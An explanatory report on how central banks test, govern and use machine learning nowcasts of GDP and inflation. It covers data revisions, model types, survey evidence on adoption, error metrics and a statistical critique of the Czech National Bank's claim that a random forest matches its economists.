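# Oversight of machine learning nowcasts in central bank and budget decisions

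## What is a nowcast, and how does it reach a decision?

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the current or just-ended period, made before the official figure comes out. Central banks use nowcasts when they set interest rates, and finance ministries use them when they draw up budgets, because official growth figures lag by a month or more and these decisions cannot always wait. Most nowcasts come from statistical models with a fixed form. In recent years some institutions have added machine learning, which finds patterns in data without a formula chosen in advance, and some have begun converting news, survey comments and other text into numbers for a model. These methods can catch things that older models miss, but they also make it harder for the people responsible to see why an estimate changed.

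### Why official figures come late and then change

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is the standard example. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles it from surveys, administrative records and company data. The most complete sources, such as tax records, can take months or years to arrive, so the agency publishes early and corrects later. It releases an "advance" estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second estimate at 60 days and a third at 90 (BEA, 2026). An annual update follows each autumn, and a comprehensive one about every five years. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, follows a similar timetable. It released its first estimate of euro area growth for the third quarter of 2025 on 30 October and its next on 14 November.

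The corrections matter. Between the advance and the third estimate, US growth changed by 0.52 percentage points on average from 2000 to 2024, although the changes have more than halved since the early 2010s. Over a longer stretch the average is larger: BEA (2023) put it at 1.2 points from the advance estimate to the latest one, partly because the big updates bring in new methods as well as new data. Early estimates still got the direction of change right 95% of the time. (These are annualised rates, meaning the growth a full year would bring at that quarter's pace. Euro area figures are usually plain quarterly rates, so 2% in the American convention is roughly 0.5% in the European one.)

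The monthly data that feed a nowcast arrive on different days. GDPNow is the public nowcasting model of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, one of the US central bank's regional banks. For the second quarter of 2026, the calendar on the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) page listed the first nowcast on 30 April, a manufacturing survey on 1 May, foreign trade on 5 May, employment on 8 May, retail sales on 14 May and the last update on 28 July, two days before the advance estimate. On 8 May, a modeller had jobs data for April but trade data only up to March. Forecasters call this uneven end of the dataset the "ragged edge", and a nowcasting model has to handle it every week.

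Figures are revised after publication, so testing how a model would have done in the past requires the right data vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood on a past date. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* keeps these snapshots for the main US series. A working paper on the data set, *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2000), includes an example in which revisions alter a forecast. At the end of July 2020, the published figure for US growth in the second quarter was −32.9%. By October it had been revised to −31.4%. Using the October figure to test how a model would have performed in August gives the model information that nobody had at the time.

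### Forecasts, densities and numbers from text

A forecast is any estimate of an outcome that the forecaster does not yet know, usually one in the future. A nowcast is a forecast for a period that has already begun or has just ended, so some of the evidence is already available. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, add that forecasters keep revising a nowcast until the official release. Even so, the last GDPNow estimate before each release missed the advance figure by 0.77 percentage points on average between 2011 and mid-2025, which is more than the typical gap between the BEA's advance and third estimates.

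A single number does not show this uncertainty. A density forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as a 50% chance that growth will fall between 0.1% and 0.3%. These probabilities are reliable only if the model is roughly right. In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (2023), Almuzara, Baker and colleagues ran a new version of their bank's model on the data available at each point in 2020. By the end of the second quarter, the band meant to contain the true figure with 68% probability was only 2.8 percentage points wide. The final nowcast, −36.6%, missed the advance estimate by 3.7 points.

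A text-derived indicator is a number that a program computes from documents such as news, survey comments or company reports, for use as an input to a forecast. One example would be the monthly share of business news stories that mention layoffs.

### How the models work

When an economy turns down, factory output, hiring and retail sales tend to fall together. A dynamic factor model exploits this by summarising many series through a few common movements, called factors. In its simplest form, the value of series *i* in month *t* is

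*yᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ*

where *μᵢ* is the series' average, *fₜ* the common factor, *λᵢ* the strength with which the series follows the factor, and *eᵢₜ* whatever is peculiar to that series in that month. The factor depends on its own past values, hence "dynamic", and this lets the model fill in months for which data are missing. The New York Fed's version takes in 35 series going back to 1985. All of them share one global factor, and subsets share others for surveys, prices and the labour market. Its economists update the nowcast every Friday and re-estimate the model each quarter. Attolico (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, points to two weaknesses: the choice of how many factors to use is partly arbitrary, and the relations are mostly linear, which suits calm periods better than crises. Pandemic data disturbed the New York model so badly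 that the bank stopped publishing it in September 2021. The New York Fed resumed two years later with a sturdier version.

A random forest is built from decision trees. A tree uses the inputs to sort past quarters into smaller and smaller groups. It might separate the quarters in which industrial production fell by more than 1%, then split those by whether consumer confidence was low. The tree's prediction for a new quarter is the average growth of the past quarters in the group it falls into. A single tree tends to fit noise in its data, so a random forest grows many, each on a random part of the data, and averages their predictions. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) describes a forest that three European Central Bank (ECB) economists are testing for euro area GDP. It has 1,000 trees, considers a third of the inputs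 at each split and keeps at least ten observations in every final group. It is a quantile regression forest, which predicts a range of likely outcomes; the ECB already uses one for inflation. Forests handle thresholds well, such as an energy price that does little harm until it passes some level. But every prediction is an average of past outcomes, so a forest trained on data up to 2019 could not have predicted a fall in GDP as large as the one in 2020.

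Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and they can follow written instructions. When a model is used to read text for a nowcast, it receives a document and a question, such as whether a firm's report describes rising or falling demand, and returns a label or a score. Ordinary software then averages the scores for the month, and the average enters a factor model or a forest like any other series. A person can label a sample of the same documents and compare the results. Zhao and colleagues instead had four language models search the web and produce hourly nowcasts for sixteen US indicators on their own, with no statistical model. Because a language model may recall past figures from its training data, a fault known as memorisation, the researchers collected every nowcast before the official number existed.

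### One update, worked through

Suppose a factor model predicts that industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities, will grow 0.2% this month. The statistical office then publishes −0.3%. The difference, which nowcasters call "news", is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 percentage points. If the model gives the series a weight of 0.12, the GDP nowcast changes by 0.12 × (−0.5) = −0.06 points, so an estimate of 0.30% becomes 0.24%.

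A new figure changes the nowcast only if it differs from the model's prediction. If the model had already predicted −0.3%, the same figure would have left the nowcast unchanged, and if it had predicted −0.6%, the fall in production would have raised the nowcast. The weight on the surprise is estimated, and it depends on how informative the series is about GDP and how early it arrives.

On 15 September 2017, the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2017) recorded a fall of 0.898% in that month's industrial production release, against a predicted rise of 0.193%. The difference, multiplied by a weight of 0.265, took 0.29 percentage points off the third-quarter nowcast. Capacity utilisation, the share of industrial capacity in use, was released the same morning and took off another 0.30. Together with weak retail sales and a few small items, the week's data lowered the estimate from 2.06% to 1.34%.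 The bank's economists knew that Hurricane Harvey had caused part of the drop in manufacturing, and they warned in a note that the model was likely to overstate the damage. They did not change the estimate because the platform was fully automated and did not allow corrections. Almuzara and colleagues dropped capacity utilisation from the 2023 version of the model because it duplicated industrial production too closely.

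A nowcast can also change without a new month of data, because earlier figures are revised. The ECB's nowcast for the third quarter of 2025 rose on 16 September mainly because of revisions to industrial production figures that had already been published. In a linear model, the effect of surprises on the nowcast is the sum of each surprise times its weight, but in a forest, the effect of one surprise depends on the values of all the other inputs, so economists need further methods to explain what moved the estimate.

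### From the model to the committee

The ECB's main short-term models produce a new estimate of euro area growth every two weeks, twelve for each quarter. Factor models and a related type of model predict output in industry, services and construction, and a simple regression, the "bridge equation", turns those predictions into an estimate of GDP growth. In its guide, the ECB (2016) calls such early estimates "purely mechanical". They become one input to the staff projection, the official forecast that a central bank's economists prepare for the policy committee. To prepare it, the economists combine models with judgement, meaning changes they make on grounds outside the model.

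ECB staff draw up this projection four times a year, working with the euro area's national central banks in June and December. In these joint rounds, each national bank drafts figures for its own country, and a second national bank reviews them in a conference call. A working group of forecasters settles any open questions, and a committee of senior staff finalises the report. It then goes to the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. According to Eraslan and colleagues, staff finish around the middle of the quarter's second month, so the projection for the current quarter is based on about half a quarter of evidence. The models keep running after that, and staff use the updates to see what has changed since the projection closed.

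A person can step in at several points on this path:

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data release | Data analysts | Find an error, or flag a one-off such as a storm or a strike |
| Model run | Modellers | Compare it with other models, drop an input, or withdraw the model |
| Short-term assessment | Staff economists | Overrule the model by judgement and record the reason |
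| Staff projection | Reviewers and senior staff | Question the figures and send them back |
| Decision | Committee members or the minister | Give the projection little weight, or decide against it |

The power in the last row is real. According to the ECB's *About the macroeconomic projections*, the Governing Council does not endorse the staff figures, which need not reflect its views. In a finance ministry, a minister makes the final decision instead of a committee, and the growth estimate usually matters because of the tax revenue it implies.

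Oversight of a nowcasting model depends largely on the model's status. The ECB's bridge equations help staff prepare decisions, and most of the checks in the table apply to them. Its GDP forest is still experimental and could be used to cross-check the main models. The Atlanta Fed publishes GDPNow, but it is not any institution's official forecast. The Atlanta Fed applies no judgement to it and does not change the code between a quarter's first nowcast and the advance estimate, so readers have to decide for themselves whether to discount it. Members of the committee that sets US interest rates also have a separate projection from the Federal Reserve Board's staff. Zhao and colleagues ran their language models as research, and no institution is accountable for them.

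Oversight has to cover the whole path, through four kinds of work. Testing measures how far a model's estimates fall from the outcomes, using the data that forecasters had at the time. Explanation traces a change in the estimate back to the inputs that caused it, which is easy with the New York Fed's table of weights but not with a random forest. Governance settles who may build, change, approve or retire a model. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to answer for a decision based on a wrong forecast. This is hard to reconcile with the ECB's arrangement, because a council that never endorsed the projection is free to disagree with it but can also distance itself from it afterwards.

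## Which central banks use machine learning to read the economy?

Most central banks that answer surveys say they use AI somewhere in their economic work. Far fewer have documented a machine learning model whose estimates help prepare interest rate decisions. The ECB's inflation model is the clearest example. Much of the gap exists because "use" can mean either one economist's experiment or a model that runs before every policy meeting.

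### What the surveys count

The widest survey comes from the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum for central bank statisticians at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Sixty jurisdictions answered between September and November 2024, almost half of them European. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, reported that economic modelling and sentiment analysis (scoring text as positive or negative) formed the largest group, at 32% of the applications that banks listed, including pilots. Chatbots and other search tools came next at 30%. The survey doesn't give the share of central banks that forecast with AI.

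A quarter of respondents had several applications in full production. Most of the others had only pilots or limited use, and 12% had nothing. (The paper's text describes the quarter as a share of use cases, but its chart note defines it as a share of respondents.) Nowcasting was one of the areas where projects had advanced further than expected, yet banks expected AI to affect monetary policy less than research or statistics. They said the main obstacles were a shortage of skills and the difficulty of managing risk. Production systems also need the IT, security and budget teams to agree, whereas one department can run a pilot alone.

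The SEACEN Centre in Kuala Lumpur, which trains central bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and does research for them, surveyed 33 institutions for *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026). Of the 19 that replied, 18 (95%) reported using AI in "economic analysis, forecasting and policy analysis". Within that category, 11 institutions selected nowcasting, 9 GDP nowcasting, 9 inflation forecasting and 12 text analysis. The survey counted pilots, and its definition of AI included chatbots and rule-based software. Only 17 of the 19 said they actively used AI tools at all, so at least one of the 18 had said elsewhere in the survey that it didn't.

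If none of the 14 institutions that did not respond nowcasts with AI, the share that does falls from 58% to 33%. The respondents differed a good deal. One planned to bring AI into macroeconomic forecasting in the coming year, and another used only ChatGPT. Sixteen respondents cited risk management and cybersecurity as a barrier, more than cited any other.

Most of the 31 central banks in a benchmark by the trade publication Central Banking still rely on traditional models for macroeconomic analysis, according to its *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026). For forecasting, economists prefer time-series models, which project a series from its own past and that of related series, and semi-structural models, which combine some economic theory with relations fitted to data. Most economics departments now supplement these with machine learning or AI. Respondents rated AI's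 effect on their work at an average of three out of five, almost 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026). But that score could reflect coding assistants as easily as forecasting models.

### Where the named models stand

Surveys can't show which models matter to decisions, so each named case needs to be graded separately. A model gets the top grade only if there is documentary evidence that staff use its output to prepare material for decision makers. A model is graded as published if the bank regularly releases its estimates to the public. All other models are graded as research, including any that a staff paper tested successfully on past data.

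| Central bank | Model | Method | Known audience | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Inflation forecast | Machine learning (quantile regression forest) | ECB staff | Used in preparing decisions |
| Bank of Canada | Nowcasts from payments data | Machine learning | Readers of staff research | Research only |
| Bank of Canada | Internal forecasting projects | Not public | Bank staff | Unknown |
| Bank of England | Services inflation forecast | Machine learning (neural network) | Readers of a staff blog | Research only |
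| Bank of Korea | GDP nowcast | Neural network plus factor model | Readers of a journal | Research only |
| Bank Indonesia | Policy credibility index from news | Machine learning | Readers of a conference paper | Research only |
| Chicago Fed | Unemployment forecast | Conventional statistics | The public | Published |
| Atlanta, New York and Cleveland Feds | GDP and inflation nowcasts | Conventional statistics | The public | Published |

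"Research only" describes the evidence. A bank may well use a model internally and never mention it.

### Bank of Canada

Payment records are attractive for nowcasting because people create them by spending, without a survey. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists two studies, from 2020 and 2023, that feed such records into machine learning models to nowcast the Canadian economy. Staff once moved the data to the Bank of Canada on physical hard drives, which often took one to two weeks. Automated pipelines now do most of that work, although people still check the incoming data.

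Researchers have also used transcripts of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors, to measure economic slack, or unused capacity. The measure updates in nearly real time, and its documented audience is readers of the research.

The Bank of Canada's internal projects are more interesting for oversight. Chapman and colleagues write that several support policy development and economic forecasting, but they name no model and no recipient. They see AI moving from experiments to a regular part of the Bank's work. They also argue that the Bank needs a systematic way to bring research insights into the policy process, which suggests that it doesn't yet have a routine way to bring new models to the Governing Council, which sets Canadian interest rates. They concede that much of the Bank's work with new data makes little intensive use of AI, beyond some machine learning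 in forecasting and some text analysis. The paper gives its authors' views, not the Bank's.

### Bank of England

The Bank of England's best-known use of machine learning to read the economy is a neural network, a model that passes data through layers of simple calculations and adjusts the connections between them until its predictions fit. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger built it in *Dissecting UK service inflation via a neural network Phillips curve* (2023) to explain why service prices were rising so fast. Services inflation had reached 6.9% in April 2023.

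A Phillips curve relates inflation to the amount of slack in the economy. Economists usually add expected inflation and past inflation to the equation. An ordinary neural network would mix all the inputs together, and nobody could say afterwards which part of the forecast came from where. Buckmann and colleagues sorted the inputs into economic groups first and gave each group a small network of its own. In simplified form, the forecast is

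*forecast = g₁(goods prices and input costs) + g₂(past services inflation and pay) + g₃(expectations) + g₄(output gap) + g₅(international prices)*

where each *g* is a separate network and the output gap is the distance between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Inside each group the relations can bend in any way that the data support. Between groups the model only adds, so an economist can read off each group's contribution.

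The data start in 1988. The model was trained on the first 12 years, then used to predict one quarter ahead from 2000 onwards and re-estimated every quarter. It attributed most of the recent surge to goods prices and input costs, and to the momentum of pay and past services inflation. In 2009 the signals from its activity data were mostly positive and it missed the fall in services inflation, even though the Bank's own output gap series was pointing down. According to the paper, periods of high inflation are rare in the data, so the model's predictions for them are less certain.

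Araujo, Doerr and colleagues overstate this model's status in *Online annex for “Artificial intelligence in central banking”*, a companion to a 2024 BIS bulletin. They write that the Bank of England "uses" neural networks to break down services inflation, but they cite only the staff blog post. That blog carries a notice that its posts don't necessarily reflect the views of the Bank or its committees.

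Later evidence suggests that the Bank of England's work on forecasting inflation with machine learning was research. In *TRUSTED AI*, published in September 2024, the Bank's chief data officer, Benford (2024), counted more than 100 research or applied projects using older forms of AI since 2014, including inflation forecasting. The machine learning that Benford described as operational was instead used to check data from financial firms, predict risk scores for bank supervisors and forecast office attendance. The central forecasting model at the time had 175 parameters and about 50 supporting models. In June 2025 Megan Greene, a member of the Bank's rate-setting Monetary Policy Committee, said that the Bank was experimenting with AI to help forecast inflation and that it had produced useful short-term predictions of the direction of consumer prices (Bloomberg Law, *AI Can Help Predict Inflation,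 Bank of England’s Greene Says*, 2025).

The Bank has meanwhile begun to document the models that do inform the committee in a series called *Macro Technical Papers*, which outside experts discuss at public forums. *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (Bank of England, 2026) describes the series as part of the response to a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting by Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. The series includes five papers from 2025, none of which mentions machine learning in its title. The GDP nowcast among them uses MIDAS (mixed-data sampling), a regression method that relates a quarterly figure to monthly series without first averaging the months.

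### Korea, Indonesia and the longer BIS list

The Bank of Korea nowcasts GDP in two steps. A conventional nowcasting model runs first, and a neural network then uses its results and current economic data to produce the final estimate. The network is a long short-term memory model, which reads a series in time order and learns which information from earlier months to keep. In the BIS annex, Araujo and colleagues report that the combination forecast significantly better than earlier methods, especially in turbulent periods such as the pandemic. The economists who developed it published their work in the Bank of Korea's own journal in 2022. Araujo and colleagues do not indicate who, if anyone, receives the nowcast before a rate decision.

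Bank Indonesia's tool measures how far financial news treats the bank's policy as credible. Experts labelled more than 12,000 news sentences to train machine learning models to pick out the relevant ones and classify them as positive or negative. The resulting indices cover how the bank formulates policy, how well that policy works, how the bank coordinates with other authorities and how it communicates. Inflation forecasts tended to be closer to the official target in periods with higher scores. This is a correlation, and news coverage may have been more positive because inflation was already under control.

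Araujo and colleagues also give a table of methods and users, which lists seventeen central banks under macroeconomic and financial analysis for monetary policy, including those of Malaysia, the Philippines, South Africa and the Czech Republic. Chile's is the only one from Latin America. The table gives the family of method but not the inputs, outputs or recipients, so these entries can't be graded. Some of them probably aren't nowcasts. The annex describes work at the Bank of Spain, the Bundesbank, the ECB and the Chicago Fed that uses neural networks to estimate complicated theoretical models of the economy, which is a different task from reading its present state.

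### The Federal Reserve's nowcasts

The Federal Reserve's well-known public nowcasts come from conventional statistical models, though they are easy to mistake for AI because software updates them on a fixed schedule. The New York Fed uses a dynamic factor model. The Atlanta Fed forecasts the components of GDP with standard statistical models and adds them up. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting* uses simple regressions on a small number of price series to update its estimates of two consumer price measures every business day.

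Chicago's unemployment forecast looks like a better candidate, because its inputs include Google searches and online job adverts. It began in June 2025 as a weekly model, which the Chicago Fed's *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025) introduced, and grew into a twice-monthly set of indicators that September. Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, set out the method. They start with 13 series, including claims for unemployment benefit, and apply partial least squares, a technique that looks for weighted sums of the inputs that move most closely with a target. The targets are two monthly rates, the share of workers who leave their jobs, *s*, and the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment, *f*. From these the model computes the unemployment rate that would result if both rates stayed where they were:

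*u = s / (s + f)*

If 1.5% of workers lost or left their jobs each month and 30% of the unemployed found work or stopped looking, the unemployment rate would settle at 1.5/31.5, or about 4.8%. A linear regression then uses the change in *u* to forecast the official figure, starting from a forecast of no change.

The model applies an older statistical method, partial least squares, to new data. Some textbooks teach the method as machine learning, and Brave and colleagues note its kinship with methods that usually carry the label. For oversight, the label matters less than the fact that people can read the weight on every input. Four series account for about 80% of the variation that the model extracts from its inputs: two measures of benefit claims, a consumer survey and Google searches. The first three are familiar indicators. Another input is the consensus forecast of professional economists,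 collected by Bloomberg. Brave and colleagues report that the model beat that consensus in a backtest from 2018 to 2026, but part of its skill came from the consensus itself.

In its first release, on 23 September 2025, the Chicago Fed (2025) forecast an unchanged unemployment rate of 4.3% for September and put the chance of a rise of 0.2 points or more at 16.9%. The official report was due nearly two weeks later. Kitco's *Chicago Fed releases interim unemployment estimate, with September at 4.3%* (2025) noted that the new series would give rate-setters an early October estimate at their late-October meeting, when they would otherwise have only the official September figure. This was a journalist's expectation and doesn't show that any of them relied on the estimate.

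### What banks have not published

Outsiders cannot tell from these documents how much a model influenced a decision. A committee usually receives a staff projection that already combines several models with a good deal of judgement. To see what one model contributed, a reader would need its estimate on the day, the staff figure before and after anyone saw that estimate, and a record of what the committee did next. The surveys, papers and speeches above include none of this for any meeting.

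Official assurances don't fill the gap. QA Financial's *AI testing takes centre stage in Bank of England's data transformation* quotes Benford as saying of the Bank's policy that "we do not use AI to make decisions". None of the models in the table makes decisions. Ordinarily, an economist looks at a model's estimate and changes a forecast by a tenth of a point, and a rule about who decides doesn't cover that.

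There is also little record of models that banks have dropped. The Korean article dates from 2022 and the Bank of England's blog post from 2023, and neither shows whether its model is still in use. The SEACEN Centre promised its respondents anonymity, so the 11 institutions that reported AI nowcasting, and their models, are not identified. Some of them may use machine learning to prepare rate decisions without any public document that shows it. The Bank of England's technical papers come closest to a public inventory, but they describe the staff's tools without recording how far the committee followed them.

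## How can a bank tell whether a machine learning nowcast is good enough?

Before a bank lets a nowcasting model influence a rate decision, it needs evidence of how well the model predicts. The usual evidence is a record of past errors, which depends on the data used in the test, how the bank counted the errors, what it compared them with and how many quarters the test covered. Tests of quarterly GDP nowcasts never cover many quarters. The Czech National Bank has compared a machine learning nowcast with its own economists more fairly than most studies do, but the result supports a weaker conclusion than the one its governor drew.

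### Backtests and live tests

The easiest test is a backtest on revised data. The modeller cuts off today's dataset at, for example, the end of 2014, fits the model to the earlier data and predicts the next quarter. The modeller then moves the cutoff forward one quarter at a time until the data run out, training the model on everything before each cutoff, which forecasters call an expanding window. But today's figures for 2014 include years of later revisions. A careless modeller may also ignore the ragged edge and use series that had not yet been published at the time of the forecast. Both mistakes make the model's errors look too small.

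A backtest on data vintages avoids both mistakes. Rusnák (2013), in *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, tested a dynamic factor model this way for 2005 to 2012. But this kind of backtest can't remove the modeller's knowledge of what happened. Anyone who builds an inflation model in 2026 knows that energy prices mattered in 2022 and will probably include them. Modellers also try many versions and keep the one that scores best. Even if twenty versions have the same true skill, their scores will differ by chance, and the top score will overstate that skill.

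Language models can also memorise outcomes. Economists at the Czech central bank asked models from OpenAI and Grok for year-ahead inflation forecasts for 2019 to 2024, and concluded that AI could not yet replace traditional methods, according to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool*. Giving the models only the data available at the time of each forecast would not have fixed the test, because they may have already seen the actual inflation figures in training.

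In a live test, the forecaster records the estimate before the outcome exists, so neither hindsight nor later data revisions can improve it. Live tests are slow, since a quarterly model produces only four results a year. They also cover only what happened while they ran, and a model can do well for three quiet years and then fail in the first recession. Someone has to store every estimate with its date, and a modeller who changes the model halfway has started a new test. If a bank runs five live tests and announces only the best, luck again affects the result.

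Testing a nowcast also requires choosing which official figure to compare it with. Suppose a nowcast is 0.7%, the first official release is 0.5% and the figure after revisions is 0.8%. The error is 0.2 percentage points against the first release and 0.1 against the revised figure. The first release allows an earlier check, but the revised figure is closer to what the economy did, which is what a rate-setter wants to know.

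### Measuring the errors

Write *yₜ* for the outcome in quarter *t*, *ŷₜ* for the nowcast and *eₜ = ŷₜ − yₜ* for the error. Over *n* quarters, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction:

*MAE = (1/n) Σ |eₜ|*

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the root:

*RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ eₜ²]*

Squaring gives large misses more weight, which can change which model scores better. Suppose an erratic model misses by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 points in four quarters, while a steady one misses by 0.3 every time. The erratic model has the lower MAE (0.25 against 0.30), but the steady model has the lower RMSE (0.30 against 0.32). A bank that fears one big mistake more than several small ones should use the RMSE. Neither measure shows whether the nowcasts tend to be too high or too low, so forecasters also look at the plain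 average of *eₜ*, called the bias.

Some models give a band instead of a single number. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it:

*coverage = (1/n) Σ 1[Lₜ ≤ yₜ ≤ Uₜ]*

Here *Lₜ* and *Uₜ* are the lower and upper ends of the band, and the bracket equals one when the outcome lies between them and zero otherwise. A 68% band should contain 68% of outcomes in the long run. Coverage alone is easy to cheat, because a forecaster could get it about right by publishing an enormous band 68% of the time and a tiny one the rest of the time.

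A good score for density forecasts therefore rewards narrow bands as well as honest ones. The pinball loss scores one quantile, meaning the level *q* below which the forecaster expects a share *τ* of outcomes to fall:

*L(τ) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q*

Say a model puts the 95th percentile of inflation at 4%. If inflation turns out to be 5%, the loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it turns out to be 3%, the loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Setting the percentile too low is costly whenever inflation goes above it, and setting it far too high costs a little every time. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the pinball loss over all quantiles and doubles it:

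*CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ L(τ) dτ*

A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) indicates a better forecast. For a forecast that gives only a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a bank can compare density forecasts and single-number forecasts on the same scale.

### What the model has to beat

An average error of 0.2 points means little without a benchmark. The least demanding benchmark is a random walk, a forecast that repeats the last known value. An autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values, is slightly more demanding. Economists have long found even these simple forecasts hard to beat for inflation, as *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges.

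A bank can also compare a machine learning nowcast with the tools it already has. The ECB names bridge equations, dynamic factor models, vector autoregressions (which predict several series from one another's past) and MIDAS regressions as the most widely used. A random forest that beats a random walk but loses to the bank's current factor model adds little, unless the two tend to make large errors at different times, in which case their average may be more accurate than either. The staff's own estimate is usually the hardest benchmark to beat.

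Comparing a machine learning nowcast with an official forecast is fair only if both were made with the same information. A model run in the last week of a quarter will often beat an official forecast that staff finished six weeks earlier, and the later data may be the whole reason.

### The Czech comparison

In *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture at Kyoto University, Czech National Bank governor Aleš Michl announced that a machine now matched the bank's staff at forecasting GDP. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that the bank began adding machine learning to its GDP nowcasting in 2023. The bank uses dozens of indicators that arrive before the official figure, including weekly data on electricity consumption and truck traffic. The model in the comparison is a random forest of 1,000 trees, and nobody changes its output.

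The bank's economists forecast the same quarters using all the bank's models and their own judgement. Both sides had the same data and forecast on the same day. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the forest's was 0.22. Michl predicted that the machine would soon be better.

The test has run live since 2023, so revisions and hindsight can't make the random forest look more accurate than it is, and neither side started with an advantage. But EconoTimes does not give the number of quarters, the target or the exact measure, all of which affect how to interpret the results. It refers readers to the bank's blog, where *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?* is the relevant post.

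There are at most fifteen quarters to evaluate, from the first quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. "Average error" most naturally means the MAE, but it could be an RMSE. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the MAE is about 0.8 times the RMSE, so an RMSE of 0.22 would mean an MAE of about 0.18. A nowcaster who aims at the first release may also look worse when judged against revised figures, and vice versa.

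The economists' estimate may also have depended on the forest's. The economists used all the bank's models, which have included machine learning since 2023. If they saw the forest's estimate before settling on their own, that would partly explain why the two errors were close. EconoTimes gives no result for a random walk or an autoregression either. If Czech growth changed little from quarter to quarter, a forecast that repeated the last figure might have had an error close to 0.2 as well.

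The forest's place in decisions is less clear than its accuracy. Machine learning is part of how the bank estimates current growth, which puts it close to the "used in preparing decisions" grade, but the forest on its own is a test entry. *Czech Central Bank Did NOT Announce It Would Use AI* (Lead Stories, 2025) reports that the bank's spokeswoman, Petra Vlčková, confirmed to fact-checkers in June 2025 that the bank had not announced plans to use AI for its macroeconomic forecasts. Her statement can be true even though the bank uses machine learning, because a nowcast of the current quarter is a different product from the main forecast. But someone who read only her answer would not have guessed that a forest had been nowcasting GDP there for about two years.

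### How many quarters are enough?

Economists usually compare two forecasters quarter by quarter. Let *dₜ* be the forest's absolute error minus the economists' absolute error in quarter *t*. If the true average of *dₜ* is zero, the two are equally accurate. The number of quarters needed to detect a real gap depends on the size of the gap, *δ*, and on how much *dₜ* varies from quarter to quarter, measured by its standard deviation *σ*:

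*n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ]²*

The 1.96 reflects a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

The gap in Prague is 0.01 points. If we assume that *σ* is 0.1, then *n* is (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)², or about 780 quarters, which is 195 years.

If anything, assuming a *σ* of 0.1 understates how many quarters the test needs. If the economists' errors follow a normal distribution with an average size of 0.21, the size of the miss has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A *σ* of 0.1 then requires a correlation of around 0.8 between the sizes of the two sides' misses, which is plausible for forecasters who share the same data. If the misses were unrelated, *σ* would be about 0.22 and the test would need nearly 4,000 quarters.

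With the fifteen quarters that the bank could have at most, and *σ* at 0.1, the 95% confidence interval around a measured gap of 0.01 runs from the forest being about 0.045 points better to its being about 0.065 points worse. The test would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.07 points or more, a third of the economists' average error. So the data are consistent with Michl's claim that the forest is as good as the economists, but also with its being noticeably worse.

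A gap of 0.01 points wouldn't change any rate decision, so there is little reason to spend two centuries looking for it. A more useful question is whether the forest is worse than the economists by more than a margin the bank would care about, say 0.05 points. If the two are equally accurate, about 25 quarters (just over six years) give an 80% chance of ruling out a forest that is worse by more than the margin. The formula is the same, with 1.64 in place of 1.96 because only one direction matters. If the forest is 0.01 points worse, the number rises to 39 quarters, or almost ten years. The bank would have to choose the margin before it sees the results, since anyone can find a margin that fits afterwards.

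Bands are harder to check than single numbers. A correct 68% band will contain all four outcomes in a year of quarterly nowcasts 21% of the time (0.68⁴). Such a year is poor evidence that the band is right, because a band so wide that it covers 95% of outcomes would contain all four 81% of the time. Over fifteen quarters, a correct 68% band will contain between 7 and 13 outcomes about 95% of the time, but a band that covers only half of all outcomes will also land in that range about 70% of the time.

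A few years of live quarterly data can still expose crude faults. Fifteen quarters would probably reveal a model that runs 0.2 points too high on average, or one whose errors are twice as large as the staff's. Unlike a backtest, they would also show whether the data arrive on time and the model runs when staff need it. But they can't rank two models of similar accuracy, confirm that a band has the right width, or show how a model behaves in a slump if there hasn't been one. The Czech economy has had nothing since 2023 like the collapse of 2020. A bank therefore needs a long backtest on data vintages alongside the live test.

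### The governor's inflation model

The Czech National Bank has documented another forest in far more detail, though this one forecasts inflation three to twelve months ahead rather than nowcasting it. Blaha and colleagues built a quantile regression forest, following an earlier model for the euro area, and trained it on 72 indicators that start in May 2002. Its single-number forecast is a weighted average of five points in the predicted range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Each month the program resets the weights to those that would have worked best over the previous year, with recent months counting for more. If inflation keeps coming in above the middle of the range, the forecast moves towards the upper percentiles.

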